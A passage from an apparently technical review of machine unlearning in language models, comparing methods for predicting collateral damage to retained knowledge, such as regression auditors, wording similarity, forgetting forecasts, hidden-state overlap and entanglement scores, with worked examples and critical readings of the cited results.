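They tried three kinds of function. Ridge regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Boosted trees are grown one after another, so that each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Unlike ridge regression, both tree methods can represent interactions between features, such as distance mattering more when the forget passages are long.

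A random split of the data into training and test pairs would have made the auditor look better than it is. The smallest topic cluster contained only 202 passages, so its ten forget sets of 50 passages each must overlap. Two of these sets share about twelve passages on average if they were drawn independently. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out whole topics. They set aside the ten forget sets of one topic for a final test. With the other 90, they trained on eight topics and tested on the ninth, repeating this until they had tested on each of the nine. They tuned each regressor's settings only on the training topics.

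They report the results as $R^2$, which is 1 minus the auditor's total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average damage. A perfect predictor scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The first two columns of results below give the score of the best regressor in each setting. The last column, taken from the same results, gives the held-out topic score of the regressor that did best in cross-validation.

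| Model and method | Best in cross-validation | Best on held-out topic | Cross-validation winner on held-out topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GA | 0.82 (forest) | 0.71 (boosted trees) | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 (boosted trees) | 0.58 (forest) | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 (boosted trees) | 0.87 (forest) | 0.82 |
| Qwen, GA | 0.87 (forest) | 0.75 (ridge) | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 (forest) | 0.69 (boosted trees) | 0.51 |
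| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 (boosted trees) | 0.89 (forest) | 0.87 |

The last column shows the performance a developer should expect in practice, because nobody can tell which regressor will do best on a new topic before measuring the damage there. In all six settings, the regressor that did best in cross-validation was not the best on the held-out topic. When the regressor is chosen without using the held-out results, the auditor explains between 50% and 87% of the variation on the new topic, which is still far better than guessing the average. Choosing this way barely lowers the figures for UNDIAL but lowers those for GA considerably. However, all six figures rest on a single held-out topic, and another topic could easily have changed the order.

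In the worst case, boosted trees for GA on Qwen, $R^2$ fell from 0.87 in cross-validation to 0.26 on the new topic. The root mean squared error (0.117) was close to the mean absolute error (0.107), so most errors were about the same size, as they would be if the auditor were off by a constant amount in one direction. A constant error doesn't change a ranking, and Su and colleagues report that rankings for GA carried over to the new topic better on Qwen than on Llama. The auditor may therefore have ranked the pairs well while misjudging the general level of damage, which is a reason to use it to sort candidates and not to forecast amounts.

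The best regressor has a root mean squared error between 0.06 and 0.08 on the held-out topic. For comparison, the damage ratio for GA on Llama is about 0.27 higher on the same topic than on other topics. The auditor can therefore easily distinguish same-topic pairs from distant ones, but a developer could have guessed that difference without help. It is harder to find the distant topics that unlearning will damage unexpectedly, and a single $R^2$ over all pairs combines performance on both tasks.

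Su and colleagues also kept each trained auditor fixed and gave it evaluation sets with a growing share of high-risk texts. The predicted damage rose steadily with that share, while random resampling of the texts made little difference. This is a reassuring check for bugs but adds little as evidence, because predicted damage would rise for any predictor that distinguishes risky texts from safe ones even slightly.

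### Which features do the work

The coefficients of the ridge regression show how each feature moves the prediction. The table lists the most informative of the published coefficients. A positive sign means more predicted damage, and $z$ is the coefficient divided by its standard error.

| Feature | Describes | Coefficient | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between centroids | the pair | −0.077 | −33.0 |
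| Similarity among passages (90th percentile) | forget set | +0.061 | 10.6 |
| Variation in word count | forget set | −0.050 | −12.8 |
| Median length in characters | forget set | +0.044 | 20.1 |
| Variation in length in characters | forget set | +0.044 | 11.0 |
| Ratio of mean word counts | the pair | −0.037 | −5.9 |
| Variation in similarity among passages | evaluation set | −0.036 | −7.3 |
| Cosine similarity of centroids | the pair | +0.016 | 7.4 |

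Euclidean distance has by far the largest coefficient, and its sign is as expected, with less damage when the sets are further apart. Cosine similarity adds little, probably because distance already contains most of the same information. The next largest coefficients are for features of the forget set alone. Unlearning long passages that closely resemble each other does more damage, regardless of which texts are affected. Su and colleagues emphasise the relation between the sets as the main determinant of damage. Their coefficients support this for distance, but much less for the other features of the pair.

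Interpreting the smaller coefficients one by one would be a mistake. Variation in word count and variation in length in characters are almost the same quantity, but their coefficients are −0.050 and +0.044, so they mostly cancel. This happens in regressions when features overlap heavily, and a slightly different sample might well have reversed the signs. The $z$-values are probably inflated, because standard formulas treat every pair as independent, while many pairs share a forget set and the training data cover only nine topics.

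To test what the 80 features contribute, Su and colleagues compared the full auditor on Llama with a version that had only the centroid features. With centroids alone, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.426 for GA, 0.353 for NPO and 0.597 for UNDIAL. With all the features, it was 0.541, 0.557 and 0.591. The other features did not improve the correlation for UNDIAL, and for GA the centroids alone gave about four-fifths of the full correlation. The extra features made a large difference only for NPO, perhaps because NPO stops updating the model on examples it has already forgotten, so the outcome depends on more than where the texts lie. A developer who ranks evaluation sets by distance, without any training runs, can hope for something close to the centroid-only figures.

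These correlations do not fit with others in the same paper. In the discussion of how to use the auditor, the best cross-validated Spearman correlations are 0.93 for GA and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models, and at least 0.51 for NPO. In the control, the full set of features gives 0.541 for GA and 0.591 for UNDIAL. Using a different test split for the control would not explain such a gap. For UNDIAL on Llama, even the held-out $R^2$ is 0.87, which requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.93.

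The linear correlation can be high while the rank correlation is low if same-topic pairs stand far above the rest and the auditor separates the two groups well but orders the distant pairs poorly. This could explain the 0.59, but the same predictions could not give both 0.59 and 0.90. The two sets of figures remain unreconciled, and the lower ones are safer to plan with until someone recomputes them from the published code and data.

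### What the predictor costs

Extracting the features for a new candidate takes almost no time. Most of the computation is in the 100 unlearning runs needed to train the auditor. Storing all their checkpoints would take 1.5 terabytes, at about 15 gigabytes each, but a developer could delete each checkpoint after measuring the damage.

Whether they pay off depends on how many later runs the screening saves. Suppose training takes $T$ runs and screening lets the developer skip a share $s$ of later candidates. After $N$ candidates, the developer has spent $T + (1-s)N$ runs, against $N$ without the auditor. The costs are equal when

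$$N = \frac{T}{s}.$$

If training the predictor takes 100 runs and screening then lets a developer skip 80% of candidates, the predictor breaks even at 125 candidates, with 100 runs for training and 25 for the candidates that remain. If screening spares only half of the runs, it breaks even at 200. The 80% is an assumption, and nobody has measured how many runs a developer could skip without missing serious damage. A new base model or unlearning method would also require a new set of training runs. A large change in the learning rate might too, because Su and colleagues kept the training settings fixed throughout.

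The auditor is also harder to justify at the scale of this study because each run was small, with five passes over 50 passages, four at a time, or a little over 60 weight updates on a single GPU. Screening makes more sense when the forget sets or models are much bigger, or when testing afterwards takes most of the effort because it involves written answers and judges. But the 100 training runs would then take more effort too, unless an auditor trained on small runs also works for large ones, which the published experiments do not test.

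Some developers cannot choose between candidate forget sets. When a person demands the deletion of their data, that data is the forget set, and the developer can use a high predicted risk only to decide where to test and what to protect.

### Similar wording instead of similar meaning

Sentence encoders mostly measure what a text is about, so a centroid distance would miss damage that spreads along some other kind of similarity. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025), the best-known argument that damage spreads this way, claims that unlearning does more damage on questions with the same sentence structure as the forget set than on questions about related people or the same profession.

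Their main experiment removed knowledge about ten famous people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 150 questions and answers. They then measured the damage on three other sets of questions, all of which the original model could answer:

- 182 questions about people closely linked to the ten, where each person's Wikipedia page links to the other's. For J. K. Rowling, this could be an actor from the Harry Potter films.
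- 150 questions about people in the same profession, such as other writers.
- 212 questions that share their structure with questions in the forget set but concern unrelated people. If the forget set asks when Rowling was born, this set might ask when Nelson Mandela was born.

To measure structure, they had GPT-4o replace names, dates and titles with a placeholder, and then counted the edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions of a character) needed to turn one question into the other. The similarity is

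$$\text{sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(s_1', s_2')}{\max(\text{length of } s_1', \text{length of } s_2')},$$

where $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the masked questions. At 0.75 or above, they count two questions as similar. Questions in the other two sets had to score 0.4 or below against the forget set, so that the comparison would be clean.

This formula measures something closer to shared wording than to syntax, the term Chang and Lee use. For example, "When was {X} born?" and "Where was {X} born?" differ by two edits out of 19 characters and score 0.89, although one is about a date and the other about a place. "In what year was {X} born?" has nearly the same answer as "When was {X} born?", but that pair scores only about 0.62.

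They unlearned with four methods and no retain term, adjusting the settings so that the model forgot a similar amount with each. Besides GA and NPO, they used IDK, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" to the forget questions, and DPO, which trains it to prefer such refusals to the true answers. Utility is the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1, that measure how well the model still answers questions. They repeated the comparison on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, with a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and 34 questions in each set. TOFU has no counterpart to the linked people. The table gives the relative drop in utility, calculated from the scores they list before and after unlearning.

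| Method | Real: linked people | Real: same profession | Real: similar wording | TOFU: same domain | TOFU: similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42.3% | 42.9% | 51.3% | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| NPO | 42.8% | 42.8% | 51.9% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| IDK | 72.1% | 73.9% | 77.4% | 70.5% | 64.2% |
| DPO | 76.0% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 54.9% | 41.8% |

Chang and Lee's published scores support the claim in only one of their two scenarios, the one with real people. There, scores dropped most on similarly worded questions under all four methods, by between 3.5 and 12.5 percentage points, and the order was the same when they varied the learning rate and training time. They write that scores also dropped more on similarly worded questions in TOFU, but their appendix shows a smaller drop on those questions under three methods and a tie under NPO. Two columns may have been swapped.

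Even for real people, wording may not be the cause. Questions from one template usually ask for the same *kind* of fact, such as a date of birth, so a model that gets worse at recalling dates of birth would show exactly this pattern. Chang and Lee tested the role of wording by having GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question. Under GA, the similar questions still dropped by 56% after paraphrasing, against 49% for the dissimilar ones. The gaps were 9 points under NPO and only 2 to 3 under IDK and DPO. If wording alone were responsible, paraphrasing should have removed the difference. Chang and Lee themselves conclude that underlying meaning plays some part. (The similar questions also started from a higher utility, 0.702 against 0.617, and the two groups ended up almost level, which accounts for much of what looks like extra damage.)

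A further experiment seems to give stronger evidence against distance in meaning as a predictor. The forget set was about people, yet among similarly worded questions, those about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products lost 79% to 84% under GA, compared with 51% for those about people. However, the table behind these figures contains evident copying errors. The rows for GA and NPO are identical in all four non-human categories, and the DPO score for people is the same number as the forgetting score beside it. Someone would have to rerun the experiment before it could count as strong evidence.

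The most convincing support comes from an experiment in which Chang and Lee added a retain term and varied which of the three sets supplied the retain questions. With ordinary training loss as the retain term, similarly worded retain questions reduced the damage to other similarly worded questions by 14.7 percentage points more than retain questions from the other two sets did, on average. With a KL penalty, the advantage was 7.35 points. How the damage spreads evidently depends on something these questions have in common, whether wording or type of fact.

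This doesn't refute the distance check, because Chang and Lee sorted questions by category and did not compute embedding distances. An encoder may well place two questions about dates of birth close together. Su and colleagues also used a different kind of text, encyclopedia passages, which seldom follow a template. But many forget sets, especially in benchmarks, consist of questions in a few repeated forms. For these, it takes little work to mask the names, compute the edit similarity and look separately at any evaluation questions that match, since a general average would hide them.

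### Forecasting forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers tried to predict which knowledge a model would lose before they applied the idea to unlearning. When developers fine-tune a model to correct a mistake or learn a new task, the model tends to forget other things. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) asked whether they could predict which ones. They corrected one wrong answer at a time in three models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, and recorded which of 3,600 examples from the original training the model then got wrong. For each correction and each earlier example, the forecaster had to predict whether the correction would make the model get that example wrong.

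One of their examples shows how damage can spread between unrelated texts. After they corrected FLAN-T5's answer to a multiple-choice question on evaluation research, the model gave the wrong answer when asked whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. The correction had changed the model's logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. On the corrected question, the logits of "not" and "duplicates" fell by 3.38 and 3.78, which had no visible effect because both tokens were very unlikely answers anyway. But a small part of the change carried over to the question about duplicates, where the two tokens were almost tied. There the logit of "duplicates" fell by 0.40, from −2.23 to −2.63, and that of "not" fell by 0.26, from −2.30 to −2.56, so "not" moved ahead and the model's answer changed.

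Comparing topics would not have flagged this pair. The loss occurred because two answers were nearly tied and the update shifted the model slightly toward the wrong one, and both of these are properties of the model. In principle, the shift can be calculated. To a first approximation, the change on the earlier example is the change on the corrected one multiplied by a factor that depends on how similar the two examples' gradients are. Calculating that factor exactly takes far too much compute for a language model in which all the weights change, so Jin and Ren trained a smaller language model to approximate it. This worked tolerably on an older model, BART0, but failed on FLAN-T5.

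Their best forecaster was less transparent. They trained a language model to turn each example into a vector, so that the product of two vectors predicts whether correcting one example will cause the other to be forgotten. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the corrected example and predicts that an earlier example will be forgotten if it was often forgotten before. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of predicted losses that are correct with the share of actual losses that are predicted, on a scale up to 100. Random guessing scores low here because only 1% to 10% of the examples were forgotten.

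| Model and training | Baseline: how often the example broke before | Trained forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| BART0, all weights | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 (780 million), all weights | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 (3 billion), small set of added weights | 41.4 | 43.0 |

On both sizes of FLAN-T5, the baseline comes within a few points of the forecaster, so most of what could be predicted about forgetting was that certain examples are easily forgotten, whatever the model learns next. When Jin and Ren tested on kinds of task that were absent from training, the forecaster for BART0 fell from 75.1 to 50.1. A version without the built-in record of past losses fell to 34.9, well below the baseline's 46.2. The relation the forecaster had learned between examples transferred poorly to new tasks, and less well than the tendency of certain examples to be forgotten.

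Imperfect forecasts still helped reduce forgetting. When the researchers corrected many errors in a row on BART0 without protecting against forgetting, the model lost 9.3% of its earlier correct answers. Mixing random earlier examples into the training reduced this to 5.8%, and mixing in the examples the forecaster had flagged reduced it to 1.6%. Knowing exactly which examples would be forgotten would have reduced it to 0.9%.

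In a larger follow-up, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, gave up on learning the relation from the texts. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo on 85 tasks, one at a time, and recorded the rise in loss on about 140,000 earlier documents after each task. This gives a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. The simplest possible summary of such a table has one number $\alpha_i$ for how much task $i$ disturbs the model and one number $\beta_j$ for how fragile document $j$ is, and estimates the forgetting as

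$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i \beta_j.$$

This formula alone explains more than half of the variation. Adding two more products of the same form raises $R^2$ to at least 0.69. The pattern was simpler on older models such as Pythia, where $R^2$ was above 0.88, and less simple on the more recent OLMo2, where it was around 0.65.

In the follow-up, ordinary measures of similarity also failed to explain which documents a model forgets when it learns a new task. On the one-billion-parameter OLMo, the Spearman correlation with actual forgetting was −0.035 for vocabulary overlap, 0.017 for the similarity of text representations, and 0.052 for the similarity of gradients. The follow-up therefore predicts forgetting from past forgetting, much as a shop recommends films from other customers' ratings. For a new task, it measures the loss on 30 random documents, finds earlier tasks with a similar pattern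 on those documents, and uses them to predict forgetting on the rest. In predicting which answers would become wrong, this method reached an F1 of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. However, the 30 measurements have to come from a model that has already trained on the new task for at least a few steps. Applied to unlearning, the method would need a short trial run, so it would not strictly be a pre-unlearning diagnostic.

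Su and colleagues took up the question for unlearning in 2026 and found distance between texts to be the strongest single predictor of damage. This appears to contradict the follow-up by Jin and Ren, which found that similarity predicts almost nothing. Differences between the tasks could account for this. Unlearning trains the model directly against the text of the forget set, which exposes similar passages to damage, while fine-tuning on instructions changes a model in ways that have little to do with the subject of a web page. Su and colleagues also used the damage ratio, which adjusts for how harsh each run is. And they predicted averages over sets of passages from well-separated topics, where the quirks of individual texts cancel out, while Jin and Ren predicted results for single documents, where those quirks may matter most.

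The baseline from fine-tuning is easy to apply to unlearning. A developer with a record of past runs can average the damage to each evaluation set across all forget sets and use that average as the forecast for the next forget set. Su and colleagues found that some topics are easily damaged regardless of the target, so this crude forecast might do well, and a trained auditor has to beat it to justify computing its features. Neither method has been shown to identify the individual passages at risk, and the near-zero correlations for single documents are a reason to doubt that text distance could.

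## Comparing the model's internal representations

A sentence encoder compares what two texts are about, but unlearning changes the language model, which may represent the same texts quite differently. A developer can instead run the original language model on the texts and compare its hidden states.

A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. The vector starts out as an embedding of the token, and each layer adds two terms to it:

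$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

Here $a^l$ comes from the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m^l$ comes from the MLP block, which works on each token separately. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, a hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers.

Damage can pass between texts with similar hidden states because all texts go through the same weights. Take a single layer that multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$. An unlearning step on a forget text with hidden state $h_f$ adds $\eta\, g\, h_f^\top$ to the matrix, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the direction in which the step pushes the output. Another text, with hidden state $h_q$, now goes through the changed matrix, and its output moves by

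$$\eta\, g\,(h_f \cdot h_q).$$

The output does not change if the two hidden states are at right angles, and it changes about as much as the output for the forget text if they are nearly identical. This is exact only for one step on one layer. In a real model, training also updates the layers below, which changes the hidden states.

### How overlap turns into damage

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, followed this effect through a whole unlearning run in models simple enough to solve by hand. They measured damage by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data.

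They begin with linear regression, which predicts a number as $x \cdot \theta$. The vector $x$ describes an example, much as a hidden state does, and $\theta$ holds the weights. They fit the model to $n$ examples and then apply GA to the squared error on one of them, $x_f$. Each step multiplies the error on $x_f$ by $1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$ and shifts the prediction for any retained example $x_q$ in proportion to its inner product with $x_f$. After $T$ steps, the expected loss on $x_q$ exceeds that of the retrained model by about

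$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \left(\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T - 1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^2 \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data. The terms left out shrink as $n$ grows.

Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that each step raises the error on $x_f$ by 10%. After ten steps, the square of the large bracket is 2.54. A retained example with an inner product of 0.9 then has an excess loss of $2.06\sigma^2$, and one with an inner product of 0.3 has $0.23\sigma^2$, so tripling the overlap multiplies the damage by nine. Another ten steps would multiply both figures by about 13 without changing their order. In this model, overlap alone is enough to rank retained examples by damage, but the amount of damage also depends on how long training lasts.

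Because the inner product is squared, a value of −0.9 is as bad as one of 0.9. Sorting texts by cosine similarity would put a text with −0.9 at the bottom of the list, so it is safer to sort by the absolute value.

With several forgotten examples, a retained example may overlap with some of them and not with others. Dolgova and Stich solved this case for random labelling, not for GA. Random labelling trains the model on the forget examples with labels chosen by coin flip, which pulls its logits on them towards zero. In a logistic regression with at least as many weights as examples, and without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), the logit of a retained example changes by

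$$\Delta z_q = \sum_{i \in \text{forget}} \alpha_i\, \Delta z_i,$$

where $\Delta z_i$ is the change on forget example $i$. To find the numbers $\alpha_i$, one looks for the combination of forget examples that comes closest to the retained example. That combination is its projection onto the space that the forget examples span. The larger the projection, the more of the change can carry over.

For example, suppose the forget examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with logits of 4 and −4, and the retained example is (0.7, −0.7, 0.1), with a logit of 5.6. Unlearning changes the forget logits to 1 and −1. The retained logit then changes by 0.7 × (−3) − 0.7 × 3 = −4.2 and falls to 1.4. But the cosine between the retained example and the average of the forget examples is zero, so comparing centroids would have marked it as safe.

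Projection can't distinguish between texts when the forget set has more independent examples than the hidden state has dimensions, because the examples then span the whole space and every text has a full projection. A developer would have to keep only the main directions, and the theory doesn't determine how many. In very long runs with weight decay, random labelling eventually pulls all logits towards zero, even for texts far from the forget set, so closeness to the forget set no longer determines which texts are damaged.

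### Why a retain term leaves nearby texts exposed

Dolgova and Stich then added fine-tuning on the complete retain set. In the limit of long training and vanishing weight decay, this restores the retrained model's predictions on every retained example, but not on other texts near the forget set.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the retained example is (1, 0), the forgotten one is (0.6, 0.8), and the retrained model has weights (3, 0), so the examples' logits are 3 and 1.8. Random labelling forces the forgotten example's logit to 0 while fine-tuning holds the retained example's at 3. The weights (3, −2.25) satisfy both conditions. The change in the second weight does not affect the retain term, because the retained example has a zero in that position. For a new text halfway between the two examples, at (0.8, 0.4), the retrained model gives a logit of 2.4 and the unlearned model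 gives 1.5.

The trouble comes from forcing the forgotten example to 0 when a retrained model would still give it 1.8. Like the new text, almost all of a language model's knowledge lies outside its retain set.

Their experiments are on image classifiers. In the main one, they removed half the pictures of couches from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After GA, accuracy was 98.6% on all retained pictures, close to the retrained model's 99.9%, but only 66.6% on the retained couches, against 99.7% for the retrained model. Influence unlearning, which estimates the effect of removing the data instead of training against it, had higher accuracy on all retained pictures (99.6%) but still only 74.6% on the retained couches. They also sorted pictures by the cosine between each picture's hidden state and the average forget vector, and found the largest losses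 at the highest similarities, on both retained and unseen pictures. However, couches share a class label as well as a similar appearance, and this has no obvious counterpart in text.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models. After unlearning, the model's answers changed more on retain examples whose representations were closer to the forget set. ROUGE-L measured the change by scoring the overlap in wording between the original and new answers. This general trend doesn't establish how reliably distance would rank individual examples.

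*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) gives some indirect support, based on facts in the forget set. Before unlearning, models recalled facts more easily if they were strongly linked to others, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After GA with a KL retain term, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25, so well-connected facts were less likely to survive. Under another method, WHP, it stayed positive. The negative correlations are weak (−0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation), and the unlearning was meant to remove these facts. But if connections between facts spread damage under one method and much less under another, a diagnostic based on overlap may well need a separate test for each method.

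### What the diagnostics compare

Researchers have built at least three diagnostics from hidden states. These differ in what they compare and in what researchers varied when testing them on language models.

| Diagnostic | What it compares | Tested on language models across | Type of change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state variance | Examples within one forget set | A few forget sets | Unlearning |
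| Variance entanglement score | A forget set and a retain set | Six models with the same two sets | Unlearning |
| CLaRE | Two single facts | Pairs of facts in three models | Editing of single facts |

A developer can use the variance to choose between forget sets. To find which knowledge is at risk, they would need a method like CLaRE, but there is no evidence from unlearning experiments that it works.

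### The spread of the forget set

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, looked at the forget set alone. They ran each forget question through the original model, took the hidden state of its last token at the penultimate layer, and measured how widely these vectors scatter around their average $\bar h$:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2.$$

This takes one forward pass per question and needs no evaluation set.

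To test whether the variance is related to damage, they unlearned one topic at a time for the same number of epochs and measured each resulting model's utility, a harmonic mean of the probabilities it gives to correct answers on material it should keep. The Pearson correlation between variance and utility was −0.714, so unlearning topics with higher variance tended to leave a worse model. The original model's confidence on the forget set was almost uncorrelated with the loss of utility (−0.021).

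The correlation would account for about half of the variation, but it comes from only a few topics. Patil and colleagues also correlated the variance with five measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention, on six topics from Counterfact, a collection of short factual statements. These correlations ranged from −0.37 to −0.61. None is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.81 in size when there are only six points.

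The theory gives a reason to expect such a link, because scattered examples tend to span more directions, so more of the model's other knowledge has a component in the space they span. But in the regression by Su and colleagues, forget sets whose passages resemble each other are associated with more damage. The researchers measured similarity with a sentence encoder, and the sign of the similarity coefficient is uncertain, so the two findings may not conflict. Still, it would be rash to assume that a forget set of similar examples is safe.

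Patil and colleagues used the variance to decide which examples to leave out of the forget set. To find outliers, they used an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that cuts the data at random. It picks one of the numbers in the vectors, picks a random threshold, divides the vectors accordingly, and repeats this until every vector is alone. An outlier is usually alone after a few cuts. If $k$ is the average number of cuts over many such trees, the score of an example is

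$$2^{-k/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where $H(n-1)$ is the sum $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}$ and $c(n)$ is the number of cuts to expect for a typical example. For 400 questions, roughly the size of their topics, $c(n)$ is 11.1. A question that is alone after five cuts scores 0.73, and one that takes 15 cuts scores 0.39. They dropped the 10% of questions with the highest scores and unlearned the rest.

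The table gives their results for ten epochs of GA on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six topics. All rows except the last are ROUGE scores, which here measure overlap with the correct answer.

| Material | Original model | Full forget set | Random 10% dropped | Outliers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 0.997 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Retain set | 0.546 | 0.381 | 0.411 | 0.430 |
| Related facts | 0.820 | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.190 |
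| Real authors | 1.000 | 0.669 | 0.724 | 0.706 |
| World facts | 0.872 | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.528 |
| Overall utility | 0.433 | 0.182 | 0.211 | 0.350 |

Dropping the outliers nearly doubled overall utility compared with the full forget set, and the model forgot just as much. The other rows are less impressive. The score on related facts, which were the most exposed, still fell from 0.820 to 0.190, and a random cut did slightly better on real authors. Overall utility is a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on its lowest components, so the jump may come largely from one or two of them. When Patil and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and utility throughout training, the improvement over the full forget set was smaller but appeared under all three methods they tried (GA, training the model to refuse, and NPO).

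The model also mostly forgot the dropped questions, although it never trained on them during unlearning. Its score on them fell from 1.00 to 0.053 under GA and to 0.231 under NPO. The same spillover that causes collateral damage helped here by removing knowledge that was meant to be forgotten. For a legal deletion request, however, a developer could hardly leave out a tenth of the data and rely on spillover to remove it.

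It is less clear that lower variance caused the improvement. The variance fell almost in proportion to the share of questions dropped, but the benefit was greatest at 10%, dipped at 20% and stayed roughly level from 30% on. The choice of algorithm also mattered. On the trade-off between forgetting and overall utility (a higher score is better), dropping questions at random scored 0.353 and the Isolation Forest scored 0.387. Two other standard ways of finding outliers scored 0.358 and 0.366, not much better than random dropping. If scattered examples cause the harm, any sensible way of removing them should help more than that.

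### The variance entanglement score

Variance can't distinguish a scattered forget set that lies far from everything else from one that runs right through the knowledge the developer wants to keep. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, therefore proposed a score that includes the retain set. In the appendix of their own study, Wybitul and colleagues call it the variance entanglement score and describe it as a comparison of the spread within the groups and the separation between them. In full, it is

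$$\text{VES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\lVert h_i - \mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}\lVert h_j - \mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_R - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_F - \mu\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $R$ is the retain set, $F$ the forget set, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ their average hidden states, and $\mu$ the average over both sets together. A higher score means more entanglement.

As a toy example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the retain set is (0, 0) and (2, 0). Its average is (1, 0) and its spread is 1. The table compares this retain set with three forget sets.

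| Forget set | Average | Spread | Separation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (4, 0), (6, 0) | (5, 0) | 1 | 4 | (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5 |
| B: (2, 0), (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1 + 1) / 1 = 2 |
| C: (5, 4), (5, −4) | (5, 0) | 16 | 4 | (1 + 16) / 4 = 4.25 |

For set A, the average over all four vectors is (3, 0). Each group average is 2 away from it, so the separation is ½ × (4 + 4) = 4. Set B has moved closer to the retain set, and its score rises to 2, as it should.

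Set C has the highest score although neither of its vectors comes within 5 of a retained one, while set B shares a vector with the retain set. The score rises when the sets overlap, but also when either set is scattered. The cause can't be identified from the score alone, so it is sensible to look at the numerator and the denominator separately. The score also depends on the relative size of the sets. With the same averages and spreads, a retain set much larger than the forget set pulls $\mu$ towards its own average, which can nearly halve the score. A developer comparing several forget sets should therefore use samples of equal size.

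Zhao and colleagues tested the score on image classifiers. They built forget sets of 3,000 pictures with low, medium and high entanglement, and every unlearning method they tried did worse when entanglement was high. They judged the methods by how closely their accuracy on forgotten, retained and test pictures matched a retrained model's, so the result combines incomplete forgetting with collateral damage. They set the entanglement level by sorting the pictures by distance from the overall average and taking blocks from the sorted list. The forget sets therefore also differed in how typical their pictures were, which could itself have affected the outcome.

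Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the texts fixed and changing the model. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles, separating biology from everything else for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. During the separation, biology articles could update only these reserved parts, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with the reserved parts switched off. The remaining articles trained all the weights.

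They then checked that the hidden states had moved apart. For each article, they averaged the final layer's hidden states over all tokens and scaled the result to length 1. The entanglement score and two other measures of distance between groups all showed that biology lay further from the rest the longer the separation had been on. The largest change came between 40% and 60%.

Next, they unlearned biology from each model with three methods and compared the rise in loss on retained articles at the same amount of forgetting:

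- With a weighted form of GA, which concentrates on words the model predicts confidently, the most disentangled models lost about a quarter as much as the most entangled one.
- With RMU, the difference was also about fourfold, although all the losses were tiny. The model with 20% separation broke the pattern by doing as well as the disentangled ones.
- With weight divergence regularisation, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values, the most entangled model lost only about 1.3 times as much, and the standard errors overlapped.

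On subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, weighted GA and weight divergence regularisation showed the same pattern. The curves for RMU had no clear order.

This is the best evidence so far that entanglement contributes to collateral damage, since neither the texts nor the unlearning method can explain the differences. But it is weaker than six models might suggest, because the models fall into two clusters, one with up to 40% separation and the other with 60% or more. Under weighted GA, the damage divides the same way, so the result is closer to a comparison of two kinds of model than to a smooth trend. There is also only one pretrained model for each level of separation, as the five random seeds cover only the unlearning runs.

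Wybitul and colleagues admit that they could not change entanglement alone, because altering the training may also have altered other properties of the model. One obvious candidate is where the model stores the knowledge. The training technique is designed to concentrate a subject in a chosen group of weights, and knowledge stored in one place might be easier to remove regardless of how its hidden states are arranged.

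The experiment also tests the diagnostic differently from how most developers would use it. Most developers have one model and several possible forget sets or evaluation sets, and want to know whether the score ranks those sets correctly. Wybitul and colleagues do not answer that question for language models.

### Similarity between single facts

CLaRE comes from model editing, in which developers replace a single fact, such as a person's place of birth, by making a targeted change to a few weight matrices. Edits can disturb other facts, including some with no apparent connection to the first. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict which ones from the original model:

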